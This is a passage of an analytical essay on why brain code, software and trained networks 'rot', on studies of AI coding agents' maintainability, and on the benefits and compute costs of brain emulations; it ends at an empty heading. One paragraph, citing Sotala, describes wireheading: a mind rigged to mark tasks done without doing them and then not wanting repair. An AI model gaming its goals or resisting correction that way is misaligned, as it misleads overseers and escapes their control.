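Space is less scarce in the genome than in the skull. Only about a tenth of the human genome shows signs that selection is preserving it, and some fish and plants have genomes many times larger than ours. Selection is the scarcer resource, because it can remove only so many of the harmful mutations that arise in each generation. Evolution also has a rough equivalent of the programmer's blank screen. A copying error sometimes duplicates a gene, and one copy keeps doing the old job while the other is free to change.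 Clune and colleagues list such duplication among the possible causes of modularity. Hanson's contrast between programmers, who add new code, and evolution, which must rework the old, is therefore too sharp, at least for genes.

### Rot in programs, networks and brains

#### Written software

Engineers have studied rot in programs since the 1970s, when Meir Lehman and Laszlo Belady examined successive releases of IBM's OS/360 operating system. Lehman later formulated several laws of software evolution. According to the first, a program in regular use becomes less and less satisfactory unless it keeps changing. According to the second, it becomes more complex as it changes, unless someone works to prevent this. The second law is close to what Hanson calls rot, but it implies that rot depends on how much people spend on upkeep. Maintenance makes up around 70% of the total cost of software,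 according to an analysis by Barry Boehm cited in *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026).

A study of one company suggests that old code is harder to work on, even with help from AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tracked 802 developers at a mid-sized software firm from January 2024 to April 2026. After developers began using AI tools, they produced 44% more pull requests (proposed sets of changes to a program) in projects created since 2022. In older projects the increase was only 12%, which was not statistically significant. Rot may explain the difference, but the newer projects also used more modern technology, and the study can't fully separate the two. The firm's codebase still includes a core from 2012, which is a counterexample to Hanson's picture of constant rewriting.

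#### Trained networks

A neural network doesn't decay if nobody retrains it, though its knowledge goes out of date, but continued training can make it worse at learning new tasks. Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024), in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, trained networks on a long series of tasks, each requiring them to tell two kinds of picture apart. Accuracy reached 89% on an early task but had fallen to 77% by the 2,000th, about the level of a much simpler linear network. The later tasks were no harder. The networks learned less well partly because many of their units had stopped responding to anything.

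This decline fits the definition of rot closely, but the remedy takes little computation. Dohare and colleagues repeatedly reset a few of the least useful units to random starting values, and their networks kept learning. Language models can also become harder to adapt. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) compared two versions of a small model, trained on 2.3 trillion and 3 trillion tokens of text. After further training to follow instructions, the version trained on more text scored over 2% worse on several standard tests.

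#### Brains

Hanson accepts that the learned part of brain code rots slowly, because people become less mentally flexible with age. But he sees little evidence of rot in the older, evolved systems that people use to learn.

Ageing is poor evidence about learned code, because the hardware deteriorates too. An old person's brain has lost connections and often has damaged blood vessels, which would slow down even perfectly organised code. Some abilities also hold up well, such as vocabulary, which typically keeps growing into late middle age. An emulation could help separate the effects of ageing hardware from those of accumulated learning, since its model cells need not age. If an emulated accountant still found new tax rules harder to learn after fifty years of work, accumulated learning would be the likelier explanation.

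A programmer commenting on Overcoming Bias objected to the claim about evolved code by distinguishing two kinds of adaptability. A system may adjust its own behaviour to new conditions, or someone else may be able to alter its code. "Rot" normally refers to a loss of the second kind. A chess program has rotted if its developers can't adapt it to Go because they mixed rules about chess moves into its general search method, but not merely because it can't play Go. Brains are excellent at adjusting themselves but very hard for anyone else to alter, so the programmer judged brain code to be "close to maximally rotten".

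For most of history, only evolution altered the design of brains, so one could ask whether brains have become harder for evolution to change over time. The tripling of brain size in human ancestors suggests that large changes were still possible. But some awkward designs have persisted. In vertebrate eyes, the nerve fibres run in front of the light-sensitive cells and leave a blind spot where they pass through the retina. Octopus eyes avoid this. Vertebrates have kept the arrangement for some 500 million years, presumably because so much else in the eye's development depends on it.

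Much of the brain's basic layout is similarly old. It may have lasted because it is well organised, as Hanson believes, or because almost any change to it would be fatal, and we can't tell which from its survival alone. We also see only the successes, because lineages whose brains could no longer adapt have died out, whereas engineers can still study failed software projects. Good organisation may have slowed the decay of brain code, but the long survival of brain designs is weak evidence that it did.

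### Code written by software

Hanson proposed testing his account on code written by programs. If a well-integrated brain writes fairly coherent programs, then programs, which are less integrated, should write worse ones. Hanson calls this code "code-cubed", counting brain code as the first power and the code that brains write as the second. He predicts that it will be even more modular than ordinary code, worse organised and quicker to rot. His example is the output of a compiler, a program that translates what programmers write into instructions for a processor. When the original changes, programmers run the compiler again instead of editing its old output. A commenter on Overcoming Bias adds that other tools generate code from a database description, and programmers regenerate it whenever the description changes.

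These examples are weak evidence. Programmers would discard a compiler's output even if it were well organised, because the source code contains everything they need and regenerating the output takes almost no effort. A better test would use code that software wrote and that someone then has to maintain. AI coding agents, which are language models equipped to read a project's files, edit them and run the result, now produce a lot of such code.

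Hanson expected code-cubed to be bad because its author would be modular, poorly integrated and narrow in its understanding, but a language model does not really fit that description. It is hard to change in parts, has learned from a vast amount of human code, and covers a wide range of subjects. Its training also had to fit everything into a fixed number of weights, a limit much like the one Hanson describes for brains. By his reasoning, this should have made the model fairly well integrated. But two of his other reasons do apply to coding agents, which write very fast and have plenty of empty memory to fill. Studies of their code therefore test how speed and abundant memory affect software, and test the scarcity account only loosely.

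#### Organisation

*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) required agents to build on their own earlier code. Each of its 36 problems began with a small program, which the agent then had to extend several times as the requirements grew. One problem started with a tool for searching Python files and later added other programming languages and more complex searches. An agent that had built Python into every part of its first version would have a lot to redo. At each stage, agents saw only the new requirements and the existing code, with no record of their earlier reasoning.

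Orlanski and colleagues measured "erosion", roughly the share of a program's complexity that lies in its most complicated functions, and "verbosity", the share of lines that are duplicated or needlessly long-winded. Erosion increased in 77% of the runs and verbosity in 75.5%. The agents' code was 2.0 times as eroded and 2.3 times as verbose as the code in 473 human Python projects. Asking for better code reduced the initial verbosity by up to about a third but did not slow the decline. GPT-5.5 did best of the 15 models, but it passed every test at only 14.8% of the stages.

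This evidence supports Hanson's prediction of poor organisation but not his prediction of greater modularity. Orlanski and colleagues observed agents adding new logic to functions that were already complicated, although an agent with unlimited space could have put each new feature in a separate function. In one solution to the search problem, a single function grew to 117 lines and handled every kind of rule.

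Another way to neglect organisation is to write new code for something existing code already does. *More Code, Less Reuse* (2026) reports that agents wrote more redundant code than human developers did, counting passages that do the same job in different words. Reviewers still reacted less negatively to the agents' work. *Do Coding Agents Reuse Existing Code or Reinvent the Wheel?* (2026) followed agents over several rounds of work on the same project. The agents found nearly all of their own relevant code in every round, but the rate at which they reused it fell from 83.9% to 69.1%. Forgetting where the code was can't explain this drop, which looks more like the habit Hanson expected from an author for whom new code is easy to produce.

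Other comparisons are more favourable to AI. *A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories* (2026) found more duplication in human code, mostly between files. The sample contained up to two human files for every AI file, which made matches between human files more likely, but the difference remained in a further check. *Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code* (2025) found AI code structurally simpler than human code but more repetitive, with many unused parts. *What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (2026) also describes generated code as compact and templated, and warns that overall comparisons hide large differences between models and programming languages.

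The definition of duplication probably explains some of the disagreement, since a search for copied text will miss two differently worded functions that do the same thing. How many times the code has been extended may also matter, because an agent's code can be simple when new and become tangled after five rounds of additions.

#### Upkeep

Several studies have examined whether AI-written code needs changing sooner than human-written code after a project accepts it. *To What Extent Does Agent-generated Code Require Maintenance?* (2026) found that people and agents changed AI-written files less often than human-written ones, and that humans made about 83% of the changes to the AI-written files. The paper acknowledges that few people may have used the AI-written code, or that developers may have found it hard to understand, so fewer changes do not necessarily mean that the code was good.

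In *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?*, Xia and Miller (2026) followed individual lines of code in 182 projects for about a year. Overall, developers replaced agents' lines about as often as human lines, but they replaced agents' lines 46% more often to correct something. Each rise of 10 percentage points in the share of changes a project accepted without review went with a rise of about 6% in the maintenance burden of agents' code.

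Rahman and colleagues show how much such results depend on method. They analysed 854,139 lines from 215 projects in 88 ways, varying choices such as whether to count lines or whole pull requests. Code from agents that worked under human supervision, mostly GitHub Copilot, lasted longer than human code in more of the analyses than chance would explain. For Devin, an agent that works on its own, 15 of 22 analyses found that developers changed its code sooner than human code when each line counted as independent evidence. But lines in the same project tend to change together, and only 3 of the 22 still showed a difference after the researchers allowed for this. They also found that Xia and Miller's result on corrections depends on how one classifies the reasons for a change.

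Evidence from companies and whole projects is also mixed. At the firm that He and colleagues studied, the share of pull requests written by AI rose from almost none to about 90%, while the share that developers later reversed stayed flat. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but they warn that reversals miss many defects and are a poor measure of maintainability. The share of changes that human reviewers looked at also fell from 89% to 68%, so some problems may have gone unnoticed. An earlier study by He and other colleagues, summarised by Xia and Miller, covered 807 projects that adopted the AI coding tool Cursor. Development sped up for a while, but complexity rose and stayed high, which slowed the projects in the long run. He and colleagues also cite a controlled experiment in which developers took over code that others had written with AI help, where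 Borg and colleagues found no penalty for maintainability.

Most of this research measures how long code lasts or how often people correct it, but rot is about how hard code is to change. Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026) tested that more directly in *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* They took 1,377 tasks from four collections of real programming problems and deleted the body of each function that the task involved. An agent then wrote the missing code, and they kept only versions that passed the same tests as the human original. The agent then tried to complete the task twice, once starting from its own code and once from the human code.

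Four models worked on the four collections, which gave 16 comparisons. Agents did worse with their own code in 12, equally well in one and better in three. The largest drop was 13.1 percentage points, from 45.2% of tasks solved to 32.0%. On average, agents lost about 8 points when reorganising code and 4 points when fixing bugs. Small differences in how the code checked its inputs and handled errors predicted which tasks failed better than standard measures of complexity, which generally did not explain the failures.

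Agents' code was therefore usually harder to build on, as Hanson predicted, but the experiment may exaggerate the difference. The follow-up tasks came from the history of the human code, so they may have favoured it, and the models may have seen that code in training. Patel and colleagues also ran each comparison only once per task and tested a single round of changes, whereas rot builds up over many. They did not test human developers, who might struggle with different features of the code. If agents become cheap enough to rewrite a whole program whenever its requirements change, as a compiler does, its owners will have less reason to care how fast it rots.

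## What would brains gain by moving to computer hardware?

An emulation would keep the tangled code of a brain, but it would also be a file, so its owner could do things with it that nobody can do with a living person. Kaj Sotala's *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds* (2012) surveys what minds gain by running on computers, covering both emulations (which he calls uploads) and AI systems. The philosopher Nick Bostrom lists ten such advantages in *Superintelligence* (2014), and AI Impacts reprints the passage in *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents*. Both lists mainly compare digital minds with people. Any advantage that emulations share with machine software gives them no edge over it.

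| Advantage over a living person | Emulation | Trained network | Written software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying, backup and pausing | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Gains from better chips | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| One training serves every copy | Yes | Yes | Needs no training |
| Free choice of size and design | No | Yes, before training | Yes |
| Exact memory | Only in outside records | Only in outside records | Yes |
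| Easy editing of single parts | No | Mostly no | Yes |
| Merging what separate copies learn | Unknown | Yes, during training | Yes, as stored data |

### What an emulation would share with machine software

A running emulation consists of numbers that record the strengths of its connections and the state of its cells. Copying those numbers onto a second computer is enough to create a second worker with the same memories and skills. Sotala contrasts this with raising a child, which cost between $216,000 and $252,000 over 18 years in the United States when he wrote. A child also needs two or three decades before it can do productive work.

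An emulation could also be paused and backed up. To pause it, the computer stops updating the numbers that represent its state and keeps them stored. When updating resumes, the emulation carries on from the same thought. In *The Age of Em* (2016), Hanson estimates that emulations could afford to save an archive copy at least every five minutes of their own experience, so a hardware failure would erase no more than about five minutes of it.

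Better chips would help a brain emulation because its model specifies a calculation that any sufficiently powerful computer can do. Sotala points out that even a 10% speed advantage over a rival would give a mind more than an extra month of thinking each year.

Bostrom also counts freedom from fatigue and decay as a hardware advantage, since brains tire within hours and begin to deteriorate after a few decades, while microprocessors don't. An emulation would get only part of this benefit, because an accurate model of a brain would reproduce its fatigue even though the chips don't tire. The owner would have to let the emulation sleep or replace it with a copy saved when it was fresh. Hanson thinks that even without ageing cells, emulations would become so inflexible with experience that younger ones would outcompete them, forcing them to retire within a few centuries of subjective time.

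### What stays with machine software

The designers of an AI system can use any method that works, while an emulation has to reproduce the brain's. Sotala cites a 2010 report by the US president's science advisers, according to which performance on a standard production-planning problem improved by a factor of 43 million between 1988 and 2003. Faster hardware accounted for a factor of about 1,000 and better algorithms for about 43,000. Most mental work is less well defined than production planning, so new methods may improve it much less. Engineers could find faster ways to compute the same model of a brain, but they couldn't replace the brain's way of solving a problem without giving up the emulation.

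AI companies can also choose the size of a model, training a small one to sort email and a large one to prove theorems, but an emulation has to be the size of the brain it copies. Extra chips might let it run faster, or let its owner run more copies, but they wouldn't help it keep more in mind at once. Bostrom puts human working memory at four or five chunks of information. Sotala suggests that more parallel computing could give a digital mind something like a larger working memory. An emulation would need new structure to use it, though, and someone would have to know what to add.

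Exact memory is mainly a feature of conventional software. An emulation would remember as the original brain did, with gaps and distortions, and a language model's weights don't store most facts exactly either. Both can look facts up in a database, which the emulation would do much as people do, by reading the result.

Easy editing also applies to fewer systems than the lists of advantages suggest. Sotala expected that designers could make an AI system easy to understand and modify, and that it might even read its own design documents. This describes written software much better than today's trained networks, which are hard to change one part at a time. He acknowledged that most of the advantages he listed depend on how easily someone can understand and modify a digital mind.

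### One training, a thousand workers

Copying saves most when training is long. The cost of training per hour of useful work is:

**hourly running cost × hours of training ÷ (number of copies × hours each copy works)**

Suppose, with invented figures, that an emulation costs $6 an hour to run and needs 10,000 hours of training to become a tax specialist, after which it works for 10,000 hours. The training costs $60,000, which doubles the cost of a single worker's labour to $12 an hour. If the owner makes a thousand copies after training, they work ten million hours between them, and the training adds 0.6 cents an hour. Training a thousand specialists separately would have cost $60 million.

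Training would still take about five years of full-time study at human speed, but copying lets the owner take more risks. Hanson expects employers to want little variation among workers and a lot among trainees, since they can copy the best trainee and ignore the others. If trainees' productivity follows a bell curve with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 10, the best of ten will score about 115 on average. With a standard deviation of 20, the best will score about 131. Training nine extra candidates costs $540,000, or about 5 cents for each of the ten million working hours.

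Carl Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, imagines putting thousands or millions of copies of an emulation through different teaching methods, using the best performers as the template for the next round and deleting the rest. Some of the methods would suit only the person whose copies took part, while others would help unrelated emulations too.

All this would give emulations a huge advantage over living people but hardly any over language models, because a company can already train a model once and run as many copies as it likes.

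The owner also has to pay for learning again whenever the work changes. Suppose a new tax law takes 100 hours to study. Teaching it to all thousand copies would cost $600,000. The owner could instead teach it to one copy for $600 and replace the other 999 with copies of that one, but everything those 999 had learned about their own clients would be lost.

### Why copies drift apart

Two copies of an emulation are identical only at the moment of copying. A brain learns by changing its connections, so a copy that advises farmers and one that advises film studios will soon have different connections. These differences also affect later learning, because what people notice in a new case depends on what they already know. After a few years, the two copies might give different advice to the same client.

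Engineers keep the copies of a large network identical while training it. Many chips hold the same weights, and each processes different text and calculates how the weights should change. The system averages these changes and applies the result to every copy, so all the copies learn from all the text. Bostrom imagines a billion copies of an AI program pooling new knowledge every hour. He adds that first-generation emulations could not do this, because memories must be in a standard format to be transferred directly.

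Bostrom's reason is strongest for emulations of different people, whose brains have different wiring. Two copies made from the same emulation an hour ago have the same cells and almost the same connections, so their owner could try adding together the changes in each. The longer the copies have been apart, the less likely this is to work. Brains grow new connections and lose old ones, so some connections in one copy will have no counterpart in the other. A connection may also help store different memories in the two copies, and combining the changes could then damage both memories. Nobody knows how long copies could work separately before merging failed.

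Hanson suggests that emulations might read each other's surface thoughts by putting matching brain areas into matching states. That could convey a passing thought, but probably not three years' experience with film studios. Sotala says digital minds could exchange skills only to the extent that someone can separate those skills into modules, which is difficult with brain code. Until someone solved this problem, copies would have to share knowledge as colleagues do, by talking and leaving notes.

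Most language models don't change their weights while they work, which limits what machine software gains from merging. If they learned while they worked, combining what they learned from millions of conversations would become a much larger advantage.

### Teams of copies

Shulman argues that the most productive emulations would form "superorganisms", groups of related copies whose members are willing to be deleted for the good of the group. People work much better at some times than at others, depending on how tired, distracted or bored they are. A group could save an emulation's state regularly and identify the moment when it worked best. For each short task, the group would start a copy from that moment and delete the copy afterwards. If a task needed background reading, one copy would do the reading, and the group would then save that copy and make more from it. Shulman thinks this might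 multiply productivity severalfold on tasks that take less than an hour.

Hanson calls emulation copies that last no longer than a working day "spurs". He expects them to do most of the work in the future economy he describes, at a half or a third of the usual cost. Eliminating rest would save about that much. An emulation that works 12 hours a day uses two hours of computing for each hour of work, and one that works eight hours uses three, but a spur only needs to run while it works.

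Spurs give up learning from their tasks, as Hanson acknowledges. This loss matters because learning on the job is one of the main differences between an emulation and today's language models. An emulated tax specialist who starts every morning from the same saved state will be fresh and predictable, but will never get to know a client. Spurs therefore suit work that an employer can divide into short, separate tasks, and machine software is also likely to compete strongly for that work.

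Shulman's groups would also have unusually reliable motives. Before making many copies, an owner could test a few in staged situations and inspect their software to check their loyalty. Deleting each copy after a limited time would prevent experience from changing its values. Bostrom similarly expects a "copy clan" with a common goal to avoid the conflicts that make human organisations inefficient.

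But identical minds don't automatically share a goal. Two copies of an ambitious lawyer may both want to be the senior partner. Sotala warns that emulations might cooperate no better than people do now. Shulman's argument also depends on finding people who would accept deletion. He cites a 2009 survey that asked philosophers about a machine that destroys a person's body and builds an identical one elsewhere. More than a third of the faculty surveyed thought or leaned towards thinking that the person would survive, and slightly fewer that the person would die. This is weak evidence about how people would behave when facing deletion, but employers would need only a few willing people. Shulman argues that in a competitive market, even a modest advantage in productivity would let copies of those people outbid other emulations for hardware.

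A group that controls its own copying could also recover the cost of training. A worker who is easy to copy is easy to steal, and unlimited copying would quickly drive down the wages meant to repay the training. Software companies rely on copyright to prevent this. Shulman thinks a group with stable, shared values could choose to limit its copies and keep the profits.

A team of copies of one person would still have a serious weakness, because its members would tend to overlook the same mistakes. Hanson therefore expects work teams to combine different sources of information and ways of thinking. He predicts that employers would usually copy whole teams, so they could copy a mixed group that worked well together just as they would a single worker.

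### Taking jobs back from machines

Hanson predicts that the arrival of cheap emulations would cause a reversal, in which they would take back many of the mental jobs that people had recently lost to computers. Machine software wins a job from people when it can do the job for less than they cost. If an emulation later does the same job for even less, the employer has reason to switch back to a human mind. A job changes hands in this way when:

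**cost with an emulation < cost with machine software < cost with a living person**

The figures below are invented and show the cost of one finished job.

| Job | Living person | Machine software | Emulation | Cheapest before emulations | Cheapest afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preparing a payroll | $40 | $0.10 | $5 | Machine software | Machine software |
| Settling a complaint | $40 | $15 | $5 | Machine software | Emulation |
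| Negotiating a contract | $40 | $90 | $5 | Living person | Emulation |

Handling complaints is the only job that emulations take back from machines. Machine software still does the payroll, and the contract work passes directly from living people to emulations.

Hanson infers the reversal from his expectation that emulations would soon be much cheaper than people. But they must also be cheaper than the software that replaced people, which will have undercut human wages by a few per cent in some jobs and by a factor of thousands in others. Emulations could take back jobs that were automated mainly because hardware was cheap, but not jobs such as long multiplication, for which software uses a much better method.

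The reversal would be largest if emulations arrived just after machines overtook people in many jobs, and it would shrink as machine software became cheaper. In *The Age of Em*, Hanson expected other forms of AI to be less than halfway to human-level abilities when emulations appeared, but he made that forecast before large language models were in wide use.

The reversal also depends on the supply of chips. Emulations and machine software would bid for the same hardware, so a sudden demand for emulated workers would raise its price. That would hurt whichever side used more computing per job, and might stop the reversal early. Finding people with the right skills would be less of a problem, even if few still practised them, because employers would need to train only one person for each type of job.

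### How much could anyone change?

An owner might want to improve an emulation or remove the parts it doesn't need for its job. But Hanson writes in *The Age of Em* that emulations "cannot be usefully reorganized, beyond a limited set of tweaks", though he imagines about a thousand useful tweaks by the time competition has pushed wages down.

Tweaking an emulation requires little understanding of the brain. Sotala and Shulman both suggest imitating the effects of drugs, surgery or genetic changes, and Bostrom suggests adding nerve cells to an area of the cortex or making existing cells more excitable. The owner could try each change on a copy of the emulation. Shulman expects most of these experiments to leave the emulation impaired or mentally ill, which many people would regard as a reason to forbid them. But a few might increase productivity, and an owner willing to delete the failed copies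 could build on the successful ones.

Hanson defended his doubts about larger changes in a mailing-list exchange with Rafal Smigrodzki, *Critical take on The Age of Em* (2016). He asked readers to imagine having dozens of tangled old financial programs, but only as object code, the instructions a processor runs, without the source code that programmers can read. Extracting a clean, general financial system from them would be extremely hard, he argued, and so would extracting a generic mind from brains. Smigrodzki replied that brains are modular and organise themselves from a small number of principles, and that researchers can bypass the cerebellum and spinal cord with a few hundred electrodes and still move a limb. He therefore expected that emulations could "flush away cruft" and keep their important memories and attitudes.

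The electrode example only weakly supports Smigrodzki, because it concerns movement control, which is probably the brain's most separable function. Removing a motive from deliberate thought could be much harder. His claim about the number of principles is stronger, since the genome has room only for compact rules. But those rules would mainly help someone grow a new artificial brain, while an employer who emulates an accountant is paying for what she has learned.

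A commenter on Hanson's 2017 post expected employers to remove any mental circuits a job didn't need, because processing power would be scarce and running those circuits would waste money. An emulation on a help line would lose its concern about status, so that customers could swear at it all day without offending it. An emulated programmer would lose its sexual drives and its desire for personal glory, and an emulation that only sorted images might lose the ability to speak. Another commenter doubted that employers would want to remove speech or higher thought, since both are valuable in firms today.

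Drives may also be harder to separate from skills than the help-line example implies. The worker would still have to recognise when a customer was angry, and people may do this partly with the circuits that produce their own anger. Sotala notes that the brain systems people use to understand others overlap with those that process information about themselves. Similarly, the mechanism that attaches someone to a spouse may also make them loyal to a firm.

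Weakening a drive is easier than removing it. Some antidepressants reduce people's sexual desire while leaving them able to work, so a similar change might work in an emulation. But the emulation would still need as much hardware, because the computer would have to simulate all the same cells. To save hardware, the owner would have to delete cells without damaging other functions that depend on them.

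Adding a motive carries its own risk. If an owner connected an emulation's sense of pleasure directly to finishing tasks, the emulation might learn to mark tasks as finished without doing them. Sotala discusses this kind of failure, known as wireheading, in which a mind changes itself so that it only seems to be achieving its goals. He warns that the mind might then no longer want to be repaired.

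Employers could avoid some of this editing by choosing whom to scan. On Econlib (2016), the economist Bryan Caplan predicted that they would select "robot-like humans", so that emulations would differ only modestly from other AI. Some people already hardly mind insults and enjoy repetitive work, and employers could find them without knowing how brains work. But selection can't produce a mind unlike any living person's, and emulating even the most robot-like person means running a whole brain. Hanson told the journalist John Horgan, in *When Simulations Replace Reality*, that emulations would inherit desires from evolution's "spaghetti code", including ones that no longer served a purpose.

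### Distilling an emulation

Engineers could use distillation to make an emulation smaller without knowing which parts to cut. They would record what the emulation did in many situations and train a smaller network to do the same. AI companies already shrink language models this way.

Engineers could make recordings inside the emulation or outside it. If the brain divides into regions with clear inputs and outputs, they could record the signals entering and leaving each region and train a small network to replace it. Every second of recording would provide a huge amount of data. If the regions are too entangled for this, engineers would have to rely on what the emulation said and did, which would provide far less data, since people speak only two or three words a second.

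Short-term behaviour should be much easier to distil than learning that takes years. Running an emulation for a year would give engineers over three million examples of how it behaves for ten seconds, but only one example of how a year's experience changes it. A thousand examples of a year's learning would require a thousand emulated years, which would cost about $53 million at $6 an hour. Even with a thousand copies running at once, this would take a year at human speed.

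Long-term learning is also harder to check. New connections that grow over months may have almost no effect on the next ten seconds, so a small network could pass every short test without having learned how the brain changes. Errors accumulate as well. If the network draws a slightly different lesson from one case than the emulation would, it will approach the next case differently and learn something different from that too. After a year, it might have little in common with the person it was supposed to reproduce.

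Distillation would therefore work best for jobs that don't require long-term learning, which are also the jobs best suited to spurs. A copy of a tax specialist that runs for only an hour doesn't need to be able to change over decades. A small network that reproduced her work for that hour might do just as well and cost much less to run.

The result is still an emulation, as Zanichelli and colleagues use the term, only if it keeps the brain's internal chain of causes. A model that replaced each brain region with a smaller network but preserved the signals between regions could still qualify, at a coarser level. A network with a different design that had only learned to give the same answers would at best be a simulation, like the language model trained on a diary.

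People might draw the line elsewhere. The commenter who wanted to strip out unneeded drives thought even fairly small changes in behaviour would stop most people from seeing a mind as human. An emulated help-line worker who never felt insulted might seem less human than a distilled network that had learned to sound hurt.

When comparing brain emulations with machine software, what produces a system's behavior internally matters more than the impression it gives. A network trained only on an emulation's answers would be machine software. If such networks took over the tax specialist's job, they would be using skills that came from her brain, but neither she nor her emulation would have the work.

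## What would an emulation cost to run on the chips that run AI?

In the examples so far, an emulation costs $6 an hour. Renting an H100, an Nvidia chip that AI companies use in large numbers, costs about $2 an hour, so $6 would pay for three. Published estimates of the brain's arithmetic imply that an emulation would need anywhere from about fifteen H100s to more than the world has. Most of that range comes from uncertainty about how much of the brain's biology a model has to include.

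### The level of detail

A brain simulation divides time into short steps, often of a tenth of a millisecond. At each step, the computer works out the new state of every nerve cell and every connection. The arithmetic needed is:

**number of cells and connections × operations per step × steps per second**

In the simplest models of a nerve cell, incoming signals raise the cell's voltage, which slowly leaks away, and the cell fires and resets if the voltage reaches a threshold. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, this takes as few as 4 to 40 operations per millisecond of simulated time. The Hodgkin-Huxley model, which tracks the flow of sodium and potassium through the cell's membrane, takes from a few hundred to well over a thousand. Researchers can also divide each cell into compartments so that voltage can vary between branches, but every compartment adds more operations. The most detailed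 simulations model individual atoms, but they usually cover less than a millionth of a second, which is shorter than a single nerve impulse.

*Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) estimated the computing power needed to emulate a human brain at many levels of detail. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS* lists the three estimates that participants in Sandberg and Bostrom's workshop found most plausible. The last column below divides each estimate by 67 trillion operations per second, an H100's speed at general arithmetic.

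| Level of detail | What the model tracks | Operations per second | H100s for the arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spiking network | When cells fire and how strongly they affect each other | 10¹⁸ | 15,000 |
| Electrophysiology | Electrical currents within and between cells | 10²² | 150 million |
| Metabolome | Chemical concentrations inside cells as well | 10²⁵ | 150 billion |

The roadmap's full range was wider still, from 10¹⁵ to 10³⁰ operations per second.

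Zanichelli and colleagues worked out two newer examples. The simpler one uses leaky-bucket cells. The other, which they call moderately complex, gives each cell five Hodgkin-Huxley compartments and includes how connections briefly weaken or strengthen with use. They warn that even this may leave out a lot, since a highly detailed model could need hundreds of compartments per cell. Both examples also omit long-term changes in the connections, so the emulation could not form new memories or learn.

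### Simulating the biology or matching what it computes

A pocket calculator uses thousands of transistors to add two numbers. A computer that simulated every transistor would need many thousands of operations to get the sum, but it could add the numbers directly in one. Simulating much of the brain's biology may be similarly unnecessary. A nerve cell has to stay alive, repair itself and move chemicals around, and some of this activity may make no difference to what the person thinks.

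In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), Joseph Carlsmith, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, estimated that 10¹⁵ operations per second would more likely than not be enough to perform tasks as well as a brain does, given the right software. He put the chance of needing more than 10²¹ at under 10%.

A rough calculation can give a figure near 10¹⁵ operations per second. If the brain has 170 trillion connections and a signal crosses each about once a second, there are 1.7 × 10¹⁴ signals per second. At six operations per signal, the total is about 10¹⁵. This leaves out the continuous voltage changes inside each cell, which a biological simulation has to recalculate thousands of times a second.

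AI Impacts instead estimated how fast the brain passes messages between its parts. If brains and computers have the same ratio of arithmetic to communication, this estimate implies between about 10¹⁶ and 3 × 10¹⁷ operations per second. AI Impacts had not checked this assumption.

An emulation has to preserve the brain's internal chain of causes, so it could leave out only some of the biological detail that useful computation doesn't need. Carlsmith's figure is therefore a target for someone trying to compress an emulation, for example by distillation, and doesn't show that an emulated accountant could run on fifteen chips.

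### A cost estimate from 2026

*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, an informal memo posted on LessWrong under the name djbinder, works through the cost in detail. LessWrong's *Whole Brain Emulation* page gives its date as 28 April 2026. The author used Claude extensively for the rough calculations and the writing, and Claude wrote most of the appendices, which contain the hardware estimates. But the memo sets out its steps, so readers can check them.

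This estimate uses the moderately complex model of Zanichelli and colleagues. Updating one connection takes 8 operations and happens 10,000 times a second, so each connection needs 80,000 operations per second, and all 170 trillion need 1.36 × 10¹⁹. The 86 billion cells add only 3 × 10¹⁷, although each cell needs far more operations than a connection. The total is about 1.4 × 10¹⁹ operations per second, which would take 209,000 H100s. Adding long-term learning roughly doubles the number of operations.

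Almost all of this work is unnecessary. Cells in the cortex fire only one to five times a second on average, so in nearly all of the 10,000 steps no signal reaches a given connection. An event-driven simulation updates a connection only when a signal arrives, calculating all the changes since the previous signal at once. This takes about 100 operations per signal. If a signal arrives once a second, the arithmetic for connections falls by a factor of 800.

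The overall saving is much smaller. Cells still need updating at every step because their voltages change continuously, and chips designed for orderly calculations are slow to process signals that arrive at scattered places in memory. The memo therefore assumes a saving of 10 to 50 times, with 25 as its central figure. Storing most numbers less precisely also doubles the speed of each chip.

After these savings, memory becomes the main limit. The computer must store where each connection leads, how strong it is, how it has recently been used, and what it needs for long-term learning. This takes about 32 bytes per connection, or 5.4 petabytes (million gigabytes) for the whole brain. Storing these values at lower precision reduces the total to about 3.5 petabytes. An idle connection needs as much memory as a busy one, because a signal could reach it at any moment. Each H100 has 80 gigabytes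 of fast memory.

The table follows these steps, with the chip counts recalculated from the memo's assumptions.

| Model | Operations per second | Memory | H100s for arithmetic | H100s for memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without long-term learning | 1.4 × 10¹⁹ | 2.7 PB | 209,000 | 34,000 |
| With long-term learning | 3 × 10¹⁹ | 5.4 PB | 450,000 | 68,000 |
| Event-driven, at lower precision | 1.2 × 10¹⁸ | 3.5 PB | 9,000 | 44,000 |
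| With weak connections removed | Somewhat less | 2 PB | Up to 9,000 | 25,000 |

The memo estimates that arithmetic would take about 5,000 chips after the savings, rather than 9,000, apparently because it counts the gain from lower precision twice. This doesn't affect the result, since memory requires more chips than arithmetic does with either figure.

A larger problem is that the memo's central estimate of 20,000 H100-equivalents per emulation doesn't provide enough memory. At $2 per chip-hour, those chips would cost $40,000 an hour. But the memo's main text puts the memory at 3 to 5 petabytes, which would take 37,500 to 62,500 chips with 80 gigabytes each and cost $75,000 to $125,000 an hour. The estimate falls to 20,000 only after the weakest connections are deleted, and even the remaining 2 petabytes need 25,000 chips. To fit on 20,000, the emulation would have to lose more than half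 of its connections.

It is unknown whether a person's skills would survive the removal of weak connections, and according to the memo, nobody has validated the method for biological brain simulations. Weak connections may matter together even if each is unimportant alone. Some may also be the ones that would have grown stronger as the person learned something new, so an emulation without them could do its old job well but be slow to learn another.

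### How fast it could think

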